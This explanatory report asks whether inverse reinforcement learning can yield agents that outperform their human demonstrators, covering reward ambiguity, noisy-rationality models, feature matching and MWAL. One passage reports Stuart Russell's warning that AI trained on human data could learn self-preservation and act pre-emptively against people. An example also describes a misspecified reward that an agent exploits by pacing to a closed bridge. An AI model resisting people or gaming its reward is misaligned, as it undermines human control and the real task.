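# Can inverse reinforcement learning produce agents that outperform the humans they learn from?

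## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what counts as exceeding the human?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a machine infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is. The machine can then search for the behaviour that scores highest, which may differ from anything people showed it. It may therefore outperform the people it learns from if the inferred reward matches what they were trying to do, but it will repeat any of their mistakes that are built into the reward.

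### Basic concepts

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program or robot that acts) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers usually model this mathematically as a Markov decision process. On a walk to the railway station, for example, the *state* is the walker's current position, and the *actions* are the turns available there. *Transition probabilities* are the chances of reaching each next state after each action. A turn nearly always leads to the next street, but a locked gate may send the walker back. If the walker is in a hurry, the *reward* could be −1 for every minute on the way. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

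The *return* is the total reward over time. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Without discounting, a seven-minute walk has a return of −7 and a ten-minute walk has a return of −10. With γ = 0.9 per minute, the returns are about −5.2 and −6.5. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe the IRL problem as a Markov decision process with the reward missing, plus a record of states and actions. In their example, the actions are an expert driver's recorded steering and braking signals, and the learner has to work out what reward the driver was pursuing. The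 driver is the *demonstrator*, the general term for a human or machine whose behaviour a learner observes.

IRL is one approach to imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. The main alternative, *behavioural cloning*, uses no reward function and fits a policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded state. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) compare the two for a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it can fail at junctions the expert never visited. Its small errors also accumulate, taking the robot further from the situations in its training data. An IRL learner could infer that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and then plan routes the expert never drove.

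### Origins and reward ambiguity

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell had two motives. One was scientific, since reinforcement learning might model how humans and animals learn. The other was to give artificial agents a reward function for tasks where one is hard to write down. Related ideas are older. Rudolf Kalman studied the inverse problem for simple control systems in 1964, and economists independently developed ways to infer preferences from sequences of choices. Russell later proposed IRL as a way to teach AI systems human values.

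Ng and Russell also noted that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. They called this problem degeneracy, and later authors often call it *reward ambiguity*. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere. Every route to the station then has a return of zero, so whatever the walker does is optimal. This reward fits every possible demonstration, but an agent learns nothing from it about where to go.

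The same result follows from the condition that Ng and Russell derived for a policy to be optimal, which lecture slides from Brown University (2024) set out. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, P′ the matrix for some alternative action, I the identity matrix, and R the list of rewards, one for each state. The observed policy is optimal if, for every alternative action,

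(P − P′)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state under the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those the alternative leads to. If R is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. If the condition holds for some R, it also holds for any positive multiple of R.

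Some ambiguities are harder to spot. Suppose we change the walker's reward by adding a bonus of 3 for any turning that leads onto a bridge and a penalty of 3 for leaving the bridge. Ignoring discounting, the two cancel and the ranking of routes stays the same, so both rewards explain the walker's behaviour equally well. Rawat and Rust give the general form of such changes and warn that the rewards may no longer be equivalent when the transitions change. If the city closes the bridge, the walker still gets the bonus for the turning but never incurs the penalty for leaving the bridge. An agent with the altered reward could then collect points by repeatedly walking up to the barrier, while an agent with the original reward would take another route.

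Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that fit the observed policy, one that separates it as sharply as possible from other policies. Extra information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations, also helps. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, point out that a strict ranking from worst to best rules out the all-zero reward, because all the demonstrations would tie under it. They also cite proofs that observation alone cannot identify the correct reward, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal. But a learner may not need the correct reward just to match the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's (2004) method, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came close to an expert's performance without recovering that reward.

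### The noisily rational demonstrator

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. On that assumption an agent with the same abilities can equal the demonstrator but never do better. To find room for improvement, the learner needs an *error model*, meaning a set of assumptions about how the demonstrator's behaviour departs from the best behaviour. The most common one is that the demonstrator is *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational: better actions are more likely, and serious mistakes are rarer than slight ones. In symbols, the probability of action a in state s is

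P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number β measures how rational the demonstrator is. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), which uses the same formula with 1/β in place of β, gives the two extremes: a demonstrator who always takes the best action, and one who chooses uniformly at random.

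Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and traces its justification to the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work. The core requirement is that the relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference between their values. If there are three or more actions and better actions are always more likely, only the exponential form meets this requirement. Pitis notes that the requirement is less plausible when actions are similar. Suppose β = 1 and a walker cares only about speed. The formula gives a ten-minute route a probability of 4.7% against a seven-minute one. Adding a second, almost identical ten-minute route raises the chance of a slow walk to 9.1%, even though the walker is no more careless than before.

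Researchers also disagree about what the noise represents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) presents it as an inability to optimise the true reward. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person chooses optimally, but based on factors the researcher cannot see. Perhaps the walker took the slow street to avoid a barking dog. Both accounts use the same formula for the choice probabilities, but they have different implications for what an agent should do. It should correct errors, but correcting a response to hidden circumstances may leave the walker worse off.

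### One walk, two explanations

Suppose a walker takes ten minutes to reach the station although a seven-minute route exists. The same recorded behaviour fits two explanations. One is that the walker wants to arrive quickly and took a wrong turn. In that case, an agent acting for the walker should take the seven-minute route, and it will do better than the person it learned from. The other is that the walker likes the longer route, in which case the agent should copy the walk.

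We can use the noisily rational model to compare the two explanations. If the pleasure of the longer street is worth five minutes to a walker who likes it, the long route has a return of −5 for that walker and the short one −7. With β = 1, this walker takes the long route 88% of the time, while a walker who wants only speed takes it 4.7% of the time. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, a single long walk makes a taste for the street about 19 times as likely as a wrong turn. Twenty more mornings on the short route would reverse that conclusion, and the agent would rightly attribute the one long walk to error.

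Now suppose the walker wants speed but has never discovered the short route, so takes the long one every day. After five days, the model's odds that the walker likes the street exceed two million to one. The model assumes that errors are independent, so it can't account for a mistake that someone repeats every morning. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar case, in which a person walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted to go for a walk.

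Real travellers have preferences of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward model with 360 million parameters. The trips reflected trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, so a learner that treated every slow route as a mistake would have misinterpreted many of the trips.

Rawat and Rust show that a learner can also fit the data perfectly without improving on the demonstrator, by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. An agent that chooses by the noisily rational formula with β = 1 will then take every action exactly as often as the demonstrator did, including wrong turns. A good fit to the demonstrator's behaviour is therefore no evidence that a reward can produce better behaviour.

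### Standards for exceeding the demonstrator

Claims that a learner has "outperformed" its teachers rest on different comparisons. Brown and colleagues define two of them. Write J(π) for the expected return of the learned policy π, and J(τ) for the return of a single demonstration τ, both under the true reward function. For a set D of m demonstrations, the learner beats the *average demonstration* if

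J(π) > (1/m) Σ J(τ),

with the sum running over the demonstrations in D. It beats the *best demonstration* if

J(π) > max J(τ).

A third standard compares the learner with the best available humans, whether or not they supplied any demonstrations. In this report, a learner is *superhuman* only if it outperforms those humans. A learner that only gets more reward than its demonstrations is *better than the demonstrator*.

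Suppose the walker with 20 seven-minute walks and one ten-minute walk is truly aiming for speed, so the return for each walk is minus its time in minutes. The average return is about −7.14. An agent that always takes seven minutes beats that average and ties with the best demonstration. An agent that finds a five-minute path through a yard also beats the best demonstration, but it only ties with a neighbour who has used that path for years.

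These standards can differ widely in difficulty. Beating the average of a few clumsy demonstrations may take little skill, but beating the best one can be hard when outcomes depend partly on chance, because the learner's expected return has to exceed what may have been the demonstrator's luckiest attempt. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022) proposes the more demanding goal of behaviour that is unambiguously better than all the human demonstrations. In a simulated moon landing, that could mean touching down both closer to the pad and more smoothly than every human attempt, which would be better however one weighed precision against smoothness.

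All of these definitions except the last depend on the true reward function. Experimenters have one when they use a game or simulator that keeps score. Nobody has one for the walker, and the choice of reward function can change whether the agent counts as exceeding the human. If the longer street really is worth five minutes of pleasure, the average return of the 21 walks is about −6.9, and the agent that always takes seven minutes falls below it, even though its behaviour and the record it learned from are the same as before.

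### Where an advantage could come from

An agent could exceed its demonstrator through better execution, better planning or a better grasp of the aim.

Execution is the most straightforward way to exceed the human. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, list faster reactions and more precise control among machines' advantages over human demonstrators. A person may know exactly what a task requires and still perform it badly. Brown and colleagues mention people who are good at a task but struggle to operate a robot remotely, and others whose timing or physical limitations hold them back. If a learner can infer what such a person was attempting, a steadier machine can carry it out.

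Better planning means finding a better route to the same aim. Shah and colleagues also describe machines as more rational than people and as having perfect memory. An agent with a complete street map could find the yard path that the walker missed. Planning can exceed human ability when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe chess programs that received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and became superhuman by playing against themselves. An IRL agent has to infer its reward before it can plan this way, and it will then pursue whatever reward it has inferred.

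It is harder for an agent to understand the aim better than the demonstrator does, because the demonstrator is its main source of evidence about that aim. But this is possible in principle when demonstrators are still finding out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models a person who acts on an estimate of the reward, and whose total error over T steps grows more slowly than T, so the average error shrinks towards zero. For example, a newcomer to a city might hurry to the station for the first few weeks and only gradually notice that a quiet street is worth the extra minutes. An agent that had watched the whole process could serve the next newcomer with the same tastes better than that person's own first choices would. The agent would have to recognise the change as learning, since the same record would also fit a person whose tastes had changed.

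## Why might a learned reward lead past the person it came from?

The case that IRL agents can outperform the people they learn from starts with the difference between what people want and how well they pursue it. A correct reward function leaves out the mistakes, habits and limits of skill that a copied policy would include. Supporters of IRL add that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour it produces and tends to stay the same when circumstances change.

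### A shorter description of the task

Abbeel and Ng wrote in 2004 that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Russell defines backgammon by a reward of zero until the last move and then a number between −192 and +192, depending on the stakes and the kind of win. That definition fits in one sentence, whereas a policy has to give a move for every position and every roll of the dice, and the value of a single position depends on all the rolls that could follow. Russell concludes that if a short reward can define a task, inferring the reward can give a short explanation of someone's behaviour.

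People also explain each other's behaviour this way. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell gives the example of someone at a cash machine. An onlooker sees a person withdrawing money and ignores the path of each limb. If the person steps back and repeats the process, the onlooker may suspect a trick to get round the withdrawal limit or, if there is a camera nearby, think that the person is acting in a film.

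Abbeel and Ng cite similar findings from the study of movement, where simple reward functions, usually written by hand, often account for complicated behaviour. For example, assuming that primates minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, explains how they move their limbs. In Abbeel and Ng's own test, a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, a policy needs an action for each of the 16,384 squares, but the reward needs only 64 numbers, one for each region of the grid, and about nine in ten of those are zero. The number of demonstrations that their guarantee requires depends on how many numbers the reward uses, not on the size of the grid, so the learner can work out what to do in squares that the expert never visited.

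Preferring short rewards can also help a learner ignore mistakes. The walker took 20 seven-minute walks and one ten-minute walk, and "minus one for every minute" explains all but the long one. A reward that also made the long walk optimal would need an extra clause for one corner on one morning, and the learner would leave that clause out to keep the reward short.

However, the shortest reward may not be the right one. A bias can also have a short description: "keep to familiar streets" is no longer than "arrive quickly". Some aims may have no short description that a machine can use. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They suggested that the true reward might be "personal happiness", which is very hard to calculate from the positions of cars, though easy to say in English. The argument from compactness is therefore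 much stronger for games and movements than for people's broader values.

### Using a reward in new surroundings

A reward may also remain useful when the *dynamics*, or transition probabilities, change. Abbeel and Ng note that a car can't simply retrace an expert's path along a motorway, because the traffic is different each time. Steinhardt and Evans describe a larger gap between people and machines. A driver in the 1930s and a self-driving car in 2016 have similar tasks, but it is hard to use the driver's policy to improve the car's. A software agent would never perform most of the actions in books and videos.

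An agent can also outperform its demonstrator by adapting faster when the environment changes. If the city closes a bridge, a walker may go there out of habit and have to turn back. An agent that has learned the walker's reward and knows about the closure can plan a new route at once. The walker would probably find that route eventually, so the agent's advantage lasts only until the walker adapts.

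Transfer depends on the learner having seen enough variety. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The learner first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then asks for demonstrations where they would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. The researchers proved that, after the first pass, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are.

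One experiment used small random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table shows each method's regret in the worst of the new environments, multiplied by 100. Regret is the return lost compared with the best policy under the true reward, so lower is better. In the first set of training environments, rewards transferred poorly between every pair. In the second, they transferred well between some pairs and poorly between others.

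| Method | Uniformly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learner chooses after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in a single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in a single environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

IRL did much better than behavioural cloning when it drew on several environments, but worse when it had only one. This is because of reward ambiguity, where some of the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour in one environment lead to bad behaviour in others, like the bonus for approaching a bridge that later closes. More demonstrations in the same environment can't resolve this, so Villin and colleagues' theorem for entirely new environments includes an error that remains however long the expert keeps demonstrating, unless the training environments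 reveal every part of the reward that matters in the new one.

Choosing the right environments can save the expert a lot of time. In a second experiment with 100 mazes, a learner that chose its own mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the level it reached after 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the expert wandered evenly, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than any other.

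The expert in these experiments was a program that behaved optimally by the experimenters' standard, so the agents could at best match what it would have done in the new environments. Some randomness in the expert's choices was desirable under that standard, so the agents had no noise to remove. With an imperfect expert, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the expert's shortcomings. The experiments therefore support the claim that rewards can transfer, but any advantage over a human would have to come from the human's slowness to adapt.

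### Carrying out an aim and judging the result

Once an agent knows the aim, it can use abilities that the demonstrator lacks. Suppose a darts player aims at the centre of the board but scatters the darts with a typical error of 5 cm in each direction. By averaging 25 throws, an observer can typically locate the target to within about 1 cm in each direction. A machine with a steadier arm can then hit the centre far more often than the player. Researchers tested the same idea with helicopter aerobatics. Averaging fails if the darts player always pulls to the left, because the average will be to the left as well.

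Search offers larger gains because it can find actions that nobody demonstrated, such as backgammon moves better than any in the games a machine learned from. In the talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) said that machines already looked further ahead than people at Go, and he expected that with more information they would also make better decisions than people in the real world.

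A learner can also exploit the fact that people are often better at judging a result than producing it. Most diners can tell a good soup from a bad one, though few could cook the good one. If a learner builds its reward from such judgments, the agent can search for results that the judges would rate highly but could not achieve themselves. The agent's performance then depends on how well people judge and is no longer limited by the demonstrations.

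Plain IRL learns only from what people do, but records of human life also contain judgments of those actions. An essay published by Edge points to the mass of written and filmed evidence about both actions and people's attitudes to them. Russell jokes that most writing is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it. A novel that describes a theft usually also describes the victim's reaction, so a learner has some reason to treat theft as something to avoid.

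How much this helps depends on the task. A patient can tell whether a drug has stopped the pain, but not whether it will damage the liver in ten years. A reward learned from the patient's reports would reliably reflect the pain relief but could miss the liver damage completely.

### Stuart Russell's proposal

Russell has proposed basing AI design on this kind of learning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell uses "preferences" to mean whatever people would want their lives to be like.

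*Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), a set of slides from a later talk, starts from the premise that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans, taking in more information and looking further into the future. But Russell also insists that skill at making decisions doesn't guarantee good ones, since a machine may be excellent at maximising its objective and still do something stupid if the objective is wrong. IRL is supposed to supply the right objective, and the machine improves on humans by pursuing it more ably.

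A machine could learn from people's bad behaviour without copying it. In the 2017 talk, Russell describes a passport official who takes bribes to feed a family and pay for the children's schooling. A machine that understood this motive would help with the school fees rather than take bribes itself. It might achieve what the official wants for the family better than the official did, using means the official never demonstrated.

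Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the idea as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what it is. Russell summarises one result as showing that, given certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, the human can expect to be at least as well off with the robot as without it. This falls well short of superhuman performance, since a robot that occasionally helped with a simple task would also meet that standard.

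Russell acknowledges that people are hard to learn from because they are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. Russell's example in the 2017 talk is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a machine. A learner that took every move as evidence of what Lee wanted would conclude that Lee wanted to lose. To avoid this, the learner needs a model of how people think, including the limits on how far ahead they can calculate. Russell thinks robots will probably need much better models of this kind to learn from irrational behaviour, so Russell's claim that robots will surpass people depends on research that was unfinished at the time.

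Russell's recent statements are consistent with this. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports an October interview in which Russell considers it unachievable to build machines that know exactly what people want. Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026) reports his warning the following month that AI systems trained on human data could learn self-preservation and take pre-emptive action against people. A machine built on Russell's first principle would have no self-preservation aim of its own, even if it learned about human preferences from people who fear death.

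### Random noise and consistent bias

A small calculation shows both how IRL can improve on a person and how it can go wrong. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B. A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. The person is noisily rational with β = 1, so the probability of choosing A is

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731.

The person therefore chooses the better action 73.1% of the time and earns 0.731 per choice on average. A learner that sees enough choices can invert the formula. The logarithm of the odds, ln(0.731 / 0.269), is 1, so the learner correctly infers that A is worth 1 more than B. An agent that optimises this reward always chooses A and earns 1 per choice, 37% more than the person.

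Now suppose the person has a systematic bias and chooses B 73.1% of the time, although A is still the better action. Perhaps B is the familiar option, or its drawbacks come later. The person earns 0.269 per choice. The same learner calculates ln(0.269 / 0.731) = −1 and assigns B a reward 1 higher than A's. The agent therefore always chooses B and earns 0, while an agent that simply copied the person would have earned 0.269.

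More data improves the result in the first case and worsens it in the second. If the learner is told that the two rewards differ by 1 but not which is higher, it should favour whichever action the person chose more often. The agent's average reward per choice is then as follows.

| Choices observed | Learning from the noisy person | Learning from the biased person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
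| 5 | 0.876 | 0.124 |
| 9 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

After one observation, the agent does as well as the person because it can only repeat what it saw. With more observations, it outperforms a person whose mistakes are random, because it removes the noise from their choices. It does worse than a person with a consistent bias, because it follows the bias even where that person occasionally decided well. The choices alone do not show whether a person's pattern is a bias or a real preference. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that this need to recognise mistakes is the central difficulty in surpassing people.

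The possible gain per choice from removing noise is also fairly small. If A is better than B by an amount d and β = 1, the person loses d / (1 + eᵈ) per choice on average. This loss peaks at about 0.278, when d is about 1.28. When d is much larger, a noisily rational person hardly ever chooses B, and at d = 10 the average loss is less than 0.0005. An agent therefore can't gain much by correcting large mistakes between known options, though it can still gain a lot by avoiding thousands of small errors or by finding options that the person never considered.

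Biases have no such limit. A person could choose the worse action 73.1% of the time even when it is worth 10 less, and an agent that always chose it would lose a further 2.69 per choice on average. If the two actions differ in value by 1 in every decision, and a share s of the person's decisions are biased, the agent's average change is 0.269 × (1 − 2s). The agent therefore does better than the person if fewer than half the decisions are biased. If the biases affect the more important decisions, a much smaller share is enough to cancel the gain.

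### Broad and narrow IRL

The size of any improvement also depends on which aims the learner tries to infer. In 2018 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra distinguished two versions of IRL. *Broad* IRL tries to infer people's deep, long-term values, perhaps with a sophisticated model of human psychology and irrationality. *Narrow* IRL infers the more immediate aims that serve those values, and assumes people's actions are roughly optimal for achieving them.

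A narrow learner watching the walker might infer that the walker wants to catch the 8:15 train. The agent could then suggest when to leave and which streets to take. A broad learner would also try to infer why the walker catches the train. If it inferred that the walker wanted an interesting job and more time with the children, it might recommend working from home or moving to another town. Neither option appears in any record of walks to the station, and both could be worth far more than saving three minutes on the way.

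Cotra's example is the work of a personal assistant, which has many aims that are hard to write down. With a perfect reward function, a capable enough learner could become a far better assistant than any human. Broad methods leave the learner free to find new strategies, as ordinary reinforcement learning does when people reward eventual results. But in practice the reward would be a proxy that differs somewhat from what people want. Cotra warned that even if the proxy were almost right, maximising it could lead to behaviour that is disastrous by people's true values.

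Narrow IRL reduces this risk by keeping the agent close to what people already do. Cotra grouped it with imitation learning and a form of reinforcement learning in which people reward each step for how reasonable it seems. If an agent only does what a sensible human assistant might do, a mistake in its reward is less likely to make it do something extreme. Some danger remains because human assistants can also do harm. The agent also loses most of the new strategies that would have made it superhuman.

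Narrow IRL can still benefit from steadier execution and from removing noise, because neither requires the agent to go far beyond familiar behaviour. The larger gains from search and from a better understanding of people's aims require something closer to broad IRL, which gives the agent more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward. Cotra used this trade-off to introduce iterated amplification, Christiano's plan to combine many copies of a narrowly trained system into a more capable one.

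## What keeps a learner at its demonstrator's level, and what removes the limit?

Several of the best-known IRL algorithms cannot produce an agent better than its demonstrator, even when they work perfectly. They search for a policy that has the same measurable effects as the demonstrator's behaviour, and the same effects earn the same return. Later methods remove this limit, but all of them need information that the behaviour does not contain, such as which features of an outcome are good or how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour.

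### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The learner can measure the features but doesn't know how much each one matters. Let φ(s) be the list of feature values in state s, each between 0 and 1, and let w be the list of unknown weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The reward is w · φ(s), the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its weight.

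The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the average discounted totals of the features:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is V(π) = w · μ(π), where w is the vector of weights and μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. A learner can equal the demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations, without finding out what the demonstrator wants.

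The algorithm builds up a collection of policies as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

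Step 2 is the IRL step, because it guesses a reward that would explain why the demonstrator did not behave like any of the earlier policies. At the end, the learner mixes the policies. It picks one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. If ‖x‖ stands for the length of a list of numbers x, treated as an arrow in space, then

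|V(learner) − V(demonstrator)| = |w · (μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε.

The last step holds because ‖w‖ is at most 1. Because the left side is an absolute value, the learner's return can be at most ε below or above the demonstrator's. Syed and Schapire later remarked that the learner does almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly".

Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the demonstrator was trying to act optimally, not that the demonstrator succeeded, but their algorithm makes no use of this distinction. The walker who took 20 seven-minute walks and one ten-minute walk averaged about 7.14 minutes. A learner that matches this average must sometimes take the long route, even though the short one may score higher under its reward function.

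Abbeel and Ng also described a version in which a person inspects the collection of policies and picks one. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy in the collection earns no less than the demonstrator's return minus ε, and it could earn much more. This removes the upper limit, but only because the person knows something about the reward that the algorithm doesn't.

### Maximum-entropy and adversarial methods

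Many later methods have the same limit. *Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, selects the most random policy among those that match the demonstrator's average features. This settles which of the many matching policies to use, but the selected policy still has the demonstrator's average features and therefore the demonstrator's return.

The limit applies to the policy the method returns, but an agent may do better by maximising the reward the method infers. In the earlier example, a person chose the better action, A, 73.1% of the time. The maximum-entropy policy would do the same, but an agent that maximised the inferred reward would always choose A. Maximising the reward in this way depends on the assumption that the person's other choices were random errors.

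*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a policy against a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The policy earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. Behaviour clearly better than the demonstrator's would be easy to distinguish, so training discourages it.

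Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe these methods as versions of one game. The learner chooses a policy π, and an opponent then chooses the reward function f that makes the learner look worst beside the demonstrator. In symbols, the learner solves

min over π of max over f of [V(demonstrator, f) − V(π, f)].

The assumption is that if the opponent can choose a reward function f, it can also choose −f, which reverses the sign of every reward. If the learner found a policy that earned 2 more than the demonstrator under f, the opponent could switch to −f, under which the same policy earns 2 less. The learner's only safe option is to tie with the demonstrator under every reward function, so the best result it can get in this game is an advantage of zero.

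In practice, these methods match the demonstrator only approximately. In Shah and colleagues' tests on five simulated control tasks, GAIL scored higher than the average demonstration on three and lower on the other two. The theory allows such gains when the match is imperfect but gives no reason to expect them.

### Knowing which features are good

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit by restricting the opponent. They assumed that the learner knows the *sign* of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. After reversing the bad features, the learner can take every weight to be non-negative. The weights also sum to 1, and each feature lies between −1 and 1. The learner then solves

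v* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ(demonstrator)].

Here v* is the largest lead over the demonstrator that the learner can guarantee under the worst possible weights. Those weights are entirely on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest, so v* is also the largest lead the learner can have on every feature at once.

This lead can't be negative. By a theorem of John von Neumann, the value of the game is the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for those weights, and no demonstrator can do better than that. Syed and Schapire proved that their algorithm finds a policy for which

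V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v* − ε,

with high probability, given enough demonstrations and computation. The upper limit has gone, and if v* is greater than ε, the learner is better than the demonstrator.

The algorithm is called MWAL, for *multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning*. It works as follows:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights.
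3. Measure the policy's lead over the demonstrator on each feature. A negative lead means that the policy is behind.
4. Multiply each weight by a factor that is smaller the larger the lead on that feature, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, T. The final policy picks one of the T policies at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout.

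The factor in step 4 is β raised to the power ((1 − γ) × lead + 2)/4, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)) and k is the number of features. Since β is less than 1, weight shifts towards the features on which the learner is behind, and the next policy is chosen mainly to improve those. The required number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

Suppose each route to the station has two features, time saved and shops passed, and the walker's feature expectations are (5, 5). A policy with (7, 6) is also available. Feature matching passes over it and returns a policy with (5, 5). If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, the available policy's advantage is

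2w₁ + w₂ = 1 + w₁,

which is at least 1. MWAL would therefore be guaranteed to beat the walker by at least 1, minus the error.

But the walker may like saving time and dislike shops, with true weights of (0.2, −0.8). The walker's return is then 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3, and the other policy's return is 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 6 = −3.4. The learner now does 0.4 worse than the walker, although it saw the same walks and made the same calculation. Its earlier advantage depended on assuming that passing shops is good.

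Syed and Schapire advise anyone unsure of a feature's sign to include both the feature and its negative. If the learner then scores higher than the demonstrator on the feature, the opponent can put weight on the negative, so that the higher score counts against the learner. If every feature is paired with its negative, v* is zero and MWAL copies the demonstrator, as feature matching does. This protects the learner against a wrong sign but removes its chance of improving on the demonstrator.

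The tests of MWAL used a simple driving game on a three-lane motorway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In one test, the demonstrator drove at top speed and ignored collisions. In another, the demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. In a third, the learner had no demonstrator and looked for the policy with the best guaranteed return.

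| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, from the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
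| MWAL, with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

MWAL did as well with no demonstrator as with the bad one, so in that case all the improvement came from knowing the signs. The fast demonstrator may even have held the learner back. It drove at top speed, so the learner had to do the same to match it on that feature, and the learner still had a collision every two seconds. Because the learner could not beat the demonstrator on speed, v* was zero in this test. The fall in collisions was therefore a real improvement that the theorem did not guarantee.

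Brown and colleagues point out that MWAL needs hand-made features and must solve a full planning problem every round. MWAL also assumes the learner knows the transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketch a version that estimates them from the demonstrations and treats any action the demonstrator rarely took as leading to a dead end. Such a learner can recombine the demonstrator's usual actions, but it can't discover a route the demonstrator never tried.

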